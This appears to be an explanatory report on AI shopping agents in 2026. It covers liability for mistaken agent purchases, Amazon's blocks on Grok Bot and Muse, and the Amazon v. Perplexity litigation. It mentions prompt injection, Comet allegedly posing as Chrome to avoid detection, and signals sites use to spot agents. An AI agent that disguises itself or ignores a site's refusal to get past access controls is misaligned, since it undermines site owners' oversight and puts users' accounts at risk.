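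State contract law might let the customer cancel the purchase itself. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, software can make binding contracts for its user. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that people may be able to avoid such a contract if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and that companies can't remove this right in their terms. But the act deals with errors a person makes while using the other side's software. An airline could also argue that its checkout page displayed the date and the bot continued anyway.

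Chargeflow (2026), which helps merchants with chargebacks, reported in November that regulators had not applied the authority test to AI agents. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), based on an interview with the Consumer Bankers Association's head of policy, states that "no one has a clean answer yet" and that the gap is the bank's problem, not the customer's. This view is more favourable to customers than Goodwin's, though Backbase sells software to banks.

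The card networks have concentrated on evidence. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions and keep records. Those records could show that a user asked for Friday. It is unclear whether Grok Bot follows these rules when it types in a card number from a photo, because the shop then sees an ordinary card payment.

The bank has the better legal argument when an agent makes an honest mistake, but some customers will get refunds anyway because the bank can absorb a small loss without investigating. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine expects customers to seek chargebacks when an agent books the wrong hotel or a flight with too many connections. Goodwin warns shops that some of these customers will simply regret the purchase but claim that the shop failed to deliver what they had agreed to buy.

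### What changes when the customer pays through Link

Customers who connect an agent to Link, Stripe's wallet, accept more responsibility for its purchases. The version of Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) that took effect on 20 October, five days after Musk's pledge, makes them responsible even for purchases caused by "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations", except when the cause is a technical error by Stripe. These purchases also don't qualify for Link's protection against unauthorized transactions.

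Stripe can't take away rights that federal law guarantees. The CFPB says that no agreement between a customer and a financial institution can raise the customer's liability for an unauthorized debit transfer above the legal limits. But those limits don't apply if the law treats an agent's mistake as an authorized purchase.

Link may still refund some agent purchases, up to $500 each, if the shop won't help and the customer asks within 120 days. The cases it lists are duplicate charges, suspected fraud, charges without the customer's biometric approval and charges made after the customer disconnected the agent. Link doesn't refund unintended purchases, including those from the wrong shop, so a Grok Bot customer would have to ask SpaceX for that money.

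Paying through Link could also make a purchase harder to dispute with the card issuer. When Link creates a temporary card, Stripe pays the shop and charges the customer's real card for what its terms call a separate service. If the shop sends nothing, the issuer might still conclude that Stripe provided its service. Customers also lose their real card's rewards and benefits on these purchases.

Link's purchase protection is a separate insurance scheme for US residents. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* gives these limits per claim:

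- $500 for damage, loss or theft
- $250 for returns
- $500 for price protection

Link's purchase protection covers only certain shops and products, and Link emails customers when a purchase qualifies. Outside insurers provide the cover. Under Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), Stripe owes the customer nothing if an insurer refuses to pay.

### A $600 flight on the wrong day

Suppose a customer asks the bot for a flight on Friday 6 November, and on 15 October it books a $600 ticket for Thursday 5 November.

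The quickest remedy is to cancel the ticket. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking for a full refund. Most large US airlines offer the cancellation. The rule covers tickets bought directly from the airline at least seven days before departure. Booking sites don't have to follow it, though many have a similar policy.

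This booking was three weeks ahead, so a customer who notices the mistake the same evening can get the $600 back. After 24 hours, the airline's fare rules apply. Suppose the ticket is non-refundable and has no exchange value. Suppose also that a Friday ticket that cost $600 on 15 October now costs $650. The customer then spends $1,250 on a trip that should have cost $600, a loss of $650.

The card issuer would probably reject a dispute because the airline provided the ticket the bot ordered. Link's refund rules exclude unintended purchases, and its *What’s not covered for damage, loss, and theft protection?* lists tickets of any kind among the exclusions. Under the pledge, SpaceX should pay $650.

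Goodwin gives a less clear-cut example: the agent follows every instruction but books a connection with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer could argue that they had agreed only to a ticket they could use. It would be just as hard to say whether the bot had made a "mistake" under Musk's pledge.

### A $300 purchase from a fake shop

Suppose the bot pays a fake shop $300 for headphones that never arrive. The customer let the bot buy headphones, so the payment may well count as authorized. But non-delivery of a credit card purchase counts as a billing error, and the issuer should remove the charge if the customer disputes it in time. If the shop's owner has disappeared, the company that processed the shop's payments usually takes the loss.

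Some fake shops send a worthless item to create proof of delivery. The customer then has to show that the item isn't what the shop advertised. Photos and a copy of the product page would help.

If the bot used the real card number, the shop might later charge another $400. A credit card customer would owe nothing for that unauthorized charge. With a debit card, federal law would cover the $400 but probably not the original $300. Recovering the $300 would depend on a chargeback under the card network's rules.

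A temporary card from Link would prevent the second charge. Link might refund the first $300 as fraud, or refuse because the bot had chosen the wrong shop. Link's insurance probably wouldn't help, since it covers only certain merchants and excludes losses during delivery. The pledge would cover whatever the customer couldn't recover, probably nothing on a credit card and up to $300 on a debit card.

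### A thief who spends $900

If a credit card number leaks from Grok Bot and a thief spends $900 with it online, the customer owes nothing, because their permission for the bot to use the card doesn't extend to someone who stole the number. The shops that sent the goods often bear the loss through chargebacks, unless the card issuer verified the buyer at checkout.

With a debit card, timing matters more. Say the thief spends $200 on Monday, the customer finds out that day, and the thief spends another $700 on Thursday. If the customer calls the bank on Tuesday, they owe at most $50. If they wait until Friday, the calculation under Regulation E's first two tiers is:

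- $50 of Monday's $200
- up to $700 from Thursday, if the bank shows that an earlier call would have prevented it
- $50 + $700 = $750, which the regulation limits to $500

The bank must therefore refund at least $400 of the $900. It may have to refund the full $900 if it doesn't treat the stolen number as an access device, or if the network's zero-liability policy applies.

The pledge would cover up to $500, and perhaps overdraft fees, for a debit card customer who is slow to report the loss, but almost nothing for a credit card customer.

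| Loss | Card issuer | Shop | Link | SpaceX, under the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 flight on the wrong day | Probably nothing | $600 if the customer cancels in time; otherwise depends on the fare | Nothing | $650 if the customer misses the deadline |
| $300 to a fake shop | $300 on a credit card; uncertain on a debit card | Its payment company may bear the chargeback | Possibly $300 | Any remaining loss |
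| $900 theft | $900 on a credit card; at least $400 on a debit card in this example | Often repays the issuer | A temporary card prevents reuse | Up to $500 on a debit card |

### What other agents and card companies promise

SpaceX's written terms are not unusual. RedUSERS reported that Meta and OpenAI also hold users responsible for what their agents do. In 2025, OpenAI's general terms, much like Cursor's, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users if they find those terms unconscionable (grossly unfair).

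Muse asks for confirmation before each transaction by default, according to RedUSERS, but users can give it permanent permission. Stripe says customers approve every total in the chat when Muse pays through Link.

Besides the ordinary purchase protection, Link gives Muse customers a refund guarantee that Grok Bot customers apparently don't get. Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* excludes damaged or defective items, which suggests that the guarantee is for working products that the customer wants to return, so it might cover some of the agent's mistakes. It wouldn't help if the agent booked the wrong flight, because airline tickets are also excluded.

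American Express has announced the closest equivalent to Musk's pledge. Under its planned Agent Purchase Protection, described in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company would cover the full price of a mistaken purchase and other reasonable costs that result directly from it. The conditions are strict:

- The customer has an eligible US credit card.
- The agent is registered with American Express.
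- The agent has sent American Express a request that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that request.
- The customer has first tried to return the item, where possible.

American Express called this an industry first when it announced the plan in April 2026, but the protection was to start "in the future". It had not published full terms by May. It named Stripe and OpenAI as supporters of the wider project, but not SpaceX.

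Musk paid for his Lego order with an American Express card, but he asked for the most fun sets, and American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests such as "best" or "really nice". A request for a particular set at a maximum price would be much easier to check.

Older guarantees rarely cover a buyer's own mistakes. PayPal's *Buyer protection*, for example, covers missing or damaged items, but not an accurately described item that the buyer doesn't want. When an agent buys the wrong item, the seller will often have described it accurately, so this protection wouldn't apply.

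### Where the pledge would add something

The pledge would be most useful when a bot buys the wrong thing from an honest shop. The shop has supplied what the bot ordered, the issuer has no clear duty to refund the purchase, and Link sends the customer back to the agent's maker. Musk also did not attach American Express's conditions about registration or authenticated requests. His promise is therefore broader than any of these guarantees, although payment is much less certain.

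The pledge adds less protection against card theft, where the customer's remaining loss is usually small. SpaceX could still help debit card customers who reported a theft late and businesses that had given up the $50 limit. It could also pay overdraft fees and other costs that a refund of the stolen money doesn't cover.

Customers shouldn't wait for SpaceX to decide a claim under the pledge before they use their other rights. The airline's 24 hours and the issuer's 60 days keep running in the meantime, so a customer who waits could lose a refund they would otherwise have received.

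### The UK and the European Union

European customers have similar protection against theft. They usually owe at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU for unauthorized payments, but they can owe the full amount if they were grossly negligent. A bank might argue that sending a card photo to a chatbot was grossly negligent, whereas American debit card rules don't let a bank increase a customer's liability for carelessness.

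Buyers in the UK and the EU have more protection against unwanted goods. They can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they can return the wrong headphones without proving that a bot made a mistake. This right doesn't cover flights. In the UK, credit card issuers also share the seller's liability for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, which would help someone whose bot had paid a fake shop.

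European banks require customers to confirm many online payments. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, customers can put trusted shops on a list and skip this check for later payments. An agent could then buy from those shops without its user confirming each payment.

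## How and why did Amazon block Grok Bot?

Amazon stopped at least one Grok Bot with a warning about unauthorised AI agents, which left the bot unable to shop on the site and probably unable to handle returns. Amazon doesn't appear to have commented on Grok Bot, but it had blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in much the same way 25 days earlier, and most of the reasons it gave then would apply to Grok Bot too. Amazon says it wants agents to operate openly and to respect a shop's decision not to take part. Critics think it is protecting its advertising income and its own shopping assistants, and there is evidence for both their explanation and Amazon's.

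### What users reported

The user who posted the screenshot on 15 October had sent Grok Bot to buy something on Amazon when the warning appeared. According to 凤凰网, the bot could then no longer open Amazon's site at all, so it presumably lost access to the product pages as well as the checkout.

The evidence on returns is less direct. One user no longer knew what to do with his returns bot, but no published account describes a failed return. Customers normally start a return from their account pages, which a bot can't reach if it can't open the site. Customers could still return items in their own browser, and there seem to be no reports of Amazon closing accounts for using Grok Bot.

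A few users of other agents had similar trouble. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that links to X posts about Amazon blocking Grok Bot, OpenAI's agent Dots, and an agent called Instinct. The posts' identifiers give these times:

| Agent | Time of the post |
|---|---|
| Instinct | 2 October, about 14:32 UTC |
| Grok Bot | 15 October, about 03:21 UTC |
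| Dots | 15 October, about 17:50 UTC |

The last two posts are less than 15 hours apart, so Amazon may have started to detect more agents around then. But customers may have noticed the block some time after it began, and three posts are little evidence.

Press coverage added little independent confirmation of the block. 凤凰网's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), a story from the Chinese wire service Cailian Press, cites users as its source for the Grok Bot block and cites Amazon only about Muse.

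It is unclear whether Amazon was still blocking Grok Bot in early December. Coverage seems to have stopped in mid-October, and nobody appears to have reported that Amazon lifted the block. Without a deal between the companies, it probably continued.

### Was it deliberate?

A company can block an AI agent from its website unintentionally. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) attributes blocks to security measures, software that mistakes agents for scrapers (programs that copy a site's data in bulk), and companies' decisions to keep agents out. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report, describes agents failing human-verification checks even at Walmart, which had agreed to work with them.

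Amazon's block on Grok Bot looks deliberate. An ordinary anti-bot check produces a CAPTCHA or an error page, but Amazon's warning mentioned AI agents and the terms the customer had accepted.

### The block on Muse

*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported late on 20 September that Amazon had stopped Muse from shopping on its site. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse altogether. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

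TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse users who then tried to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up message that the agent was not authorised to use the site. The Verge reported that Amazon also told them Muse's "continued access" violated its policies. The Grok Bot warning included both points, so Amazon probably shows much the same message to every agent it detects. As with Grok Bot, the block affected more than purchases, since Muse also had trouble browsing products.

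Amazon complained that Meta had not disclosed that its agent, Muse, would be using the store, that Muse did not identify itself as an agent, and that it seemed to collect and keep customers' login details.

The Muse block makes it unlikely that Amazon was singling out Musk. The company had acted against both Perplexity and Meta before anyone reported a block on Grok Bot. Cailian Press presented the Grok Bot dispute as an extension of Musk's rivalry with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whose space company competes with SpaceX, but Andy Jassy replaced Bezos as Amazon's chief executive in 2021.

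### Robots.txt

A shop that wants to keep agents out can start with robots.txt, a public text file that lists which parts of a website automated programs should avoid. The file addresses programs by name. A site that wanted OpenAI's ChatGPT-User to stay away completely would include these lines:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. A cooperative program reads the file before opening other pages, but other programs can ignore it. PPC Land (2025) therefore calls such restrictions advisory.

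Amazon has used the file against AI companies since at least July 2025, when the blocked agents included ones from Anthropic, Perplexity and Google. In August 2025 it added six more programs from companies including Meta, Huawei and Mistral. Many of these were crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, often to train AI models. In November, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Amazon added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question. By October 2026 the list also included Anthropic's Claude-User and Google's GoogleAgent-Shopping.

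Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon couldn't use robots.txt to block Muse because Muse had no name of its own to list in the file, so Amazon relied on its contract terms. The same is probably true of Grok Bot, because SpaceXSI doesn't seem to have published a name that websites could use to exclude it.

Even a named agent might not obey robots.txt. Some AI companies argue that the file is for crawlers and doesn't apply when a customer has asked for a particular page. Google, for instance, tells site owners that its tools generally ignore the file when acting on a user's request.

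### Amazon's rules for agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use*, the contract that applies to customers of its store, has a section on agents. It counts as an agent any program or service that acts for someone else wholly or partly on its own, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. Grok Bot fits that definition.

ConductAtlas has the text of the more detailed Agent Terms. An agent must:

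- identify itself in every request it sends to Amazon, by including "Agent/" and its name
- not conceal that it is an agent
- stay away from any Amazon service if Amazon has asked it to

The name goes in the user-agent string, a short piece of text that browsers send with each request to identify the software making it. Grok Bot could comply by sending something like "Agent/GrokBot", but it is unclear whether it does.

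Even if Grok Bot identified itself, Amazon could still ask it to leave the site. Amazon's terms may also prevent it from buying anything. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes the terms as limiting agents to the public parts of the site, and customers normally have to log in to buy or return something. Under that rule, an outside agent that complied could compare prices on Amazon but couldn't place an order without special permission from Amazon.

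Amazon has similar rules for the merchants who sell through its site. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, agents must identify themselves, follow Amazon's agent policy and stop when told to. Despite the headline, agents that meet these conditions are allowed.

Like robots.txt, contract terms don't physically stop an agent, but Amazon can act when they are broken. It reserves the right to close customers' accounts, and those customers could lose their order history and digital purchases. It can also sue, as it did with Perplexity.

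### How Amazon could recognise the bot

To turn an agent away, Amazon first has to tell it apart from a human customer. It has not explained how it detected Grok Bot. Websites generally combine several clues:

| Clue | A customer at home | An agent on a cloud computer |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Belongs to a home or mobile provider | Belongs to a data centre |
| User-agent string | Names an ordinary browser | May name the agent or an ordinary browser |
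| Browser and hardware | Typical of a laptop or phone | May look like a virtual machine |
| Behaviour | Uneven mouse movements, scrolling and typing | May click directly, with regular pauses while the model works |
| Login | Usually from a familiar device | From a new device, often in another city |

The internet address is probably the easiest of these signals to use against Grok Bot, because the agent runs on a cloud computer in a data centre. Muse also runs in its maker's cloud. Amazon could have recognised both agents partly by their addresses, even if they used an ordinary browser.

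Perplexity's Comet was harder to detect because it runs on the customer's computer and so uses the customer's internet address. In its lawsuit, Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. One reason, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, is that Comet allegedly sent the same user-agent string as Google's Chrome browser.

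Some people shop through a work computer or a privacy service that uses a data centre, so a data-centre internet address doesn't prove that the visitor is a bot. Blocking every such address would lose a shop real customers, which gives it good reason to look for other clues too.

Taking control of Grok Bot's cloud computer helps users with a CAPTCHA, but it may not help with Amazon's block because the visit still comes from the data centre. Users can more reliably have the bot suggest a product and then order it in their own browser.

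### Does Amazon just want agents to identify themselves?

Amazon has made this demand repeatedly. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) insisted that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome and identify it openly. In a later complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon argued that it needed this information to make sure agents did not put customers at risk.

That is a reasonable concern. If Amazon knew that an agent was placing an order, it could ask the customer to confirm a large purchase or hide saved addresses. It could also tell the agent's maker about a fault affecting many customers.

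But identification can't be Amazon's only concern, because its robots.txt file excludes ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and GoogleAgent-Shopping, which all identify themselves by name. Following the identification rule would also make an agent easier to block, so SpaceX would have little reason to label Grok Bot's visits unless Amazon offered some access in return.

### A shop's right to decline

Amazon argues more broadly that an agent needs the shop's agreement as well as the customer's. In its statement on Comet, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which work with the restaurants and airlines they sell for. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson repeated the argument after the Muse block.

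The comparison with delivery apps is weaker than it sounds. Some of those apps took orders for restaurants that had never agreed to work with them, a practice California banned from 2021. Delivery apps also advertise the restaurant's food to their own customers, whereas Grok Bot acts for one buyer who may already have an Amazon account. In that respect, the bot is more like a personal assistant shopping for a customer.

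Amazon doesn't always get permission from other shops either. Since April 2025, its Buy for Me feature has used AI to buy products from their websites for Amazon customers. By March 2026, the related Shop Direct programme covered more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, and customers could buy tens of millions of those products through Buy for Me. Bloomberg reported in January that some independent merchants had found their products on Amazon without having signed up. Amazon said merchants could opt out at any time.

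凤凰网 saw a double standard in this, since Amazon expects other companies to ask first but lets its own agent shop until a merchant objects. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't justify Meta's refusal to remove Amazon's store from Muse when Amazon asked. That refusal violated even the opt-out standard that Amazon applies to itself. No public record shows whether Amazon made a similar request to SpaceX before it blocked Grok Bot.

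### Customer experience

Jassy has complained that many outside agents show the wrong prices, delivery times and stock levels, according to Stan Ventures. Amazon made a similar complaint in its statement on Comet, citing a "significantly degraded" shopping and customer service experience.

Amazon would bear some of the cost of an agent's mistakes. If Grok Bot ordered the wrong headphones, the customer would probably return them, and Amazon might have to pay for the return and handle the complaint. But Amazon doesn't seem to have published figures on how often outside agents make such mistakes, or how their orders compare with those people place themselves.

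The complaint about wrong prices also applies less to Grok Bot than to assistants that show prices from an old copy of Amazon's catalogue, which may well be out of date. Grok Bot opens the live page, so it should get the same price as any other visitor, though it may still misread the page or choose the wrong product.

Buy for Me has had similar problems. Bloomberg reported that Amazon showed a stationery shop's small stress ball as a larger version the shop didn't sell. Customers who received the small one asked the shop for refunds, and the owner had to explain that the mistake was Amazon's. This suggests that Amazon tolerates some errors when it runs the agent itself, though it doesn't make outside agents more accurate.

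### Customer data

Amazon has a stronger argument about security. An agent logged in to a customer's account can see their addresses and past orders, and may be able to pay with a saved card. Prompt injection could make the agent misuse that access.

In the Muse dispute, Amazon objected that the agent appeared to collect and keep customers' login details. Meta replied that Muse could not see passwords directly, because it kept them in protected storage. Both statements could be true, though TechSpot saw a partial contradiction. Meta's systems could store a password and enter it on Amazon's login page without showing it to the AI model.

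Grok Bot's Vault protects saved passwords in a similar way, but it doesn't stop a bot from misusing an account once it is logged in. The Shane Mac leak two weeks earlier gave Amazon good reason to be cautious, though Amazon hasn't publicly cited the leak or any theft from an Amazon account through Grok Bot.

Other companies' decisions also suggest that the security concern is genuine. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab have confirmed that they block AI agents from customers' accounts for security reasons, and neither depends on showing sponsored products to shoppers. But they have more to lose from a mistaken transfer than Amazon does from a mistaken order, so a complete block is easier for them to justify.

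### Advertising

Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, around 10% of its revenue and up from about $56 billion in 2024. Much of this comes from merchants who pay for prominent placement in search results. TechSpot, citing Forbes, suggests that protecting this income could be one of Amazon's main reasons for blocking agents.

An agent threatens Amazon's advertising business because its user may never see the ads. Someone who asks Grok Bot for the cheapest suitable kettle receives one recommendation or a finished order instead of a page of sponsored kettles. The bot may load those ads, but merchants pay to influence shoppers. If agents clicked on ads without being influenced by them, merchants would want to pay less for the clicks.

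Amazon could lose a lot of ad revenue even if few people use agents. If agents handled 1% of the shopping that Amazon's ads depend on, and the ads tied to that shopping became worthless, Amazon would lose about $686 million a year. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the share of Amazon purchases that outside agents make or would make without the block.

Amazon's advertising income shows little sign of damage from shopping agents so far. It grew by roughly 22% in 2025, the year Comet began shopping on Amazon. If advertising was a motive for blocking Grok Bot, Amazon was probably more worried about future losses than current ones.

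### The customer relationship and Amazon's own assistants

Amazon's commercial concern extends beyond advertising. A customer who visits Amazon for a kettle may also buy coffee, and Amazon learns from what they search for and ignore. If the customer starts with Grok Bot instead, SpaceX is the first to learn what they want and may send the order to another shop.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes this as a threat to Amazon's relationship with shoppers and its control of data about them. Scot Wingo, an analyst quoted by Modern Retail, thinks Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door" rather than a supplier in the background. Another analyst, Eric Seufert, argued in 2025 that retailers had no commercial reason to give outside agents broad access and would prefer narrow partnerships on favourable terms.

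The block is some evidence for this explanation. Amazon loses orders when it turns agents away, and a shop wouldn't normally do that unless it expected those orders to cost more than they were worth. The cost could come from security problems and returns, but it could also come from lost advertising and repeat visits.

Amazon has no general objection to AI shopping. It launched its own shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024, and more than 300 million people used it in 2025. Rufus could add products to a basket and automatically place an order when a price fell to the customer's target. In May 2026, Amazon combined Rufus with Alexa+ to create Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on customers' past conversations and purchases.

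Amazon introduced ads in conversations with Alexa+ in June, and Alexa for Shopping now supports sponsored products. So Amazon can still earn advertising income when an assistant does the shopping, as long as the assistant is its own. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted the robots.txt changes of August 2025, concluded that if AI shopping was the future, "Amazon wants to build it itself."

It is less certain that customers will choose Amazon's assistant, Rufus. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that people want agents to shop for them but don't want to use Amazon's. The number of Rufus users suggests otherwise, although many may have asked it a question or two without letting it buy anything.

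Jassy has left open the possibility of partnering with outside agents. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists how payment would work among the unresolved questions. The terms of a deal would reveal more about Amazon's motives than its statements have. If Amazon admitted an agent that paid a fee but still stored customers' passwords, that would suggest money had been the main obstacle. If it gave free access to any agent that identified itself and met a published security standard, that would support Amazon's own explanation.

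## Can a shop lawfully keep out a customer's AI agent?

A shop in the United States can usually keep out a customer's AI agent. An appeals court ruled in August 2026 that Amazon probably couldn't use anti-hacking law against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that shops for users. But Amazon can still restrict agents in its contract with customers, and it can block them without going to court. No court has ruled on Grok Bot. SpaceX would have a harder time than Perplexity under anti-hacking law, because Grok Bot visits shops from its provider's cloud rather than from the user's computer.

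### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Comet's agent, the Assistant, shopped there anyway. Amazon tried to block it and sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, but neither stopped it. In November 2025, Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco.

Kessler (2026) points out in *A Federal Court Just Let AI Agents Shop Amazon on Your Behalf* that the complaint had only two counts. Both were under laws against unauthorised access to computers: the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Amazon didn't sue for breach of contract, so the judges never had to decide whether the Assistant broke the store's rules.

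On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of the store, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). Those areas, such as a customer's account, require a password.

The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, had put the injunction on hold until it decided Perplexity's appeal. No court order kept Comet off Amazon in the meantime, although some coverage of the later ruling, including Kessler's, describes Comet as returning to the site.

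### What Amazon had to prove

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 to deal with hacking. Breaking it can be a crime, but victims can also sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* sets out what Amazon had to show about Perplexity:

1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorization, or went beyond the access it had.
3. It obtained information as a result.
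4. The information came from a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.
5. The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon could easily meet the CFAA's $5,000 loss requirement. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, so 50 hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour would be enough. The dispute was about access and authorization.

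Chesney focused on authorization. She found that Amazon's refusal made the Assistant's access unauthorized even if customers had let it into their accounts, though she thought the question was close. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit had ruled for Facebook in a similar dispute.

Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together. With its users' permission, it sent promotional messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told Power to stay out.

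The judges in that case compared Facebook to a bank. If a customer lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box and the friend arrives with a shotgun, the bank can ban him from the building, whatever the customer wants. If the same rule applied to Comet, Amazon would have a strong case, because it had also sent a letter and tried to block the agent.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 11 June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI.

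On 4 August, the court vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith, writing for all three judges, decided the case on access without ruling on authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, so Smith had to decide who was entering Amazon's system.

He relied heavily on a description of Comet in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. It works like this:

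1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The court also considered whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon. It held that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool.

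*Power Ventures* didn't change that conclusion. The judges in that case mostly discussed authorization and took access for granted. Cooley notes that Power's own systems also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. That case was closer, but the Assistant does more than collect data, so the court didn't treat either case as a perfect match.

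The judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, a customer who used the Assistant might have helped to commit a crime, because the same definitions apply in criminal cases. The panel applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

California's law defines access more broadly and also covers people who cause a computer to be accessed. Amazon lost on that claim too, because the judges held that the user was still the one accessing the store or causing the access.

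The panel found little evidence that Amazon would suffer serious harm without the injunction. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges found this harm rather abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. They also considered Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. Poor purchasing choices and security risks are two of the main reasons Amazon gives for keeping agents out, so the ruling was also a setback for its wider argument.

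The reasoning about access has a weak point. A tool isn't a person, but companies use tools too, so the court still had to decide whose tool the Assistant was. When a customer asks for a kettle, Perplexity's servers, not the customer, determine which links to open and which button to press. The panel held that sending instructions alone did not count as entry, but it didn't say how much control would.

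The ruling is also narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to Chesney.

### The rehearing request and the new complaint

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon also thought the panel had applied the wrong standard, because appeals judges are supposed to give a trial judge some leeway on injunctions. Amazon wanted a larger group of the court's judges to hear the case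 before the ruling came to dominate an area of law with few precedents.

The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the next day.

Amazon then changed its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The disputed statement may well concern how Comet communicates, since the August ruling depended on that. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers contacted its store directly, it could argue that the ruling rests on a false description. The new complaint appears to be still undecided.

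### What the two companies and the civil liberties groups argued

Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, according to *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026). Amazon argues that a customer can't give an outside company permission to use Amazon's computers when Amazon has refused. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) adds that Amazon objected to Comet sending sensitive data to Perplexity's servers.

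Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than a browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon's argument is stronger, because Safari fills in a form on a page the user has opened, while the Assistant can also find the page and the product. But a more capable tool can still be the user's tool, which may be why the court didn't choose between the two analogies.

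After the ruling, a Perplexity spokesperson said the company would keep fighting for people's right "to choose whatever AI they want", according to Country News. Under the court's more limited ruling, an agent's maker does not necessarily break anti-hacking law when users choose its agent, but no judge has held that shops must accept that agent.

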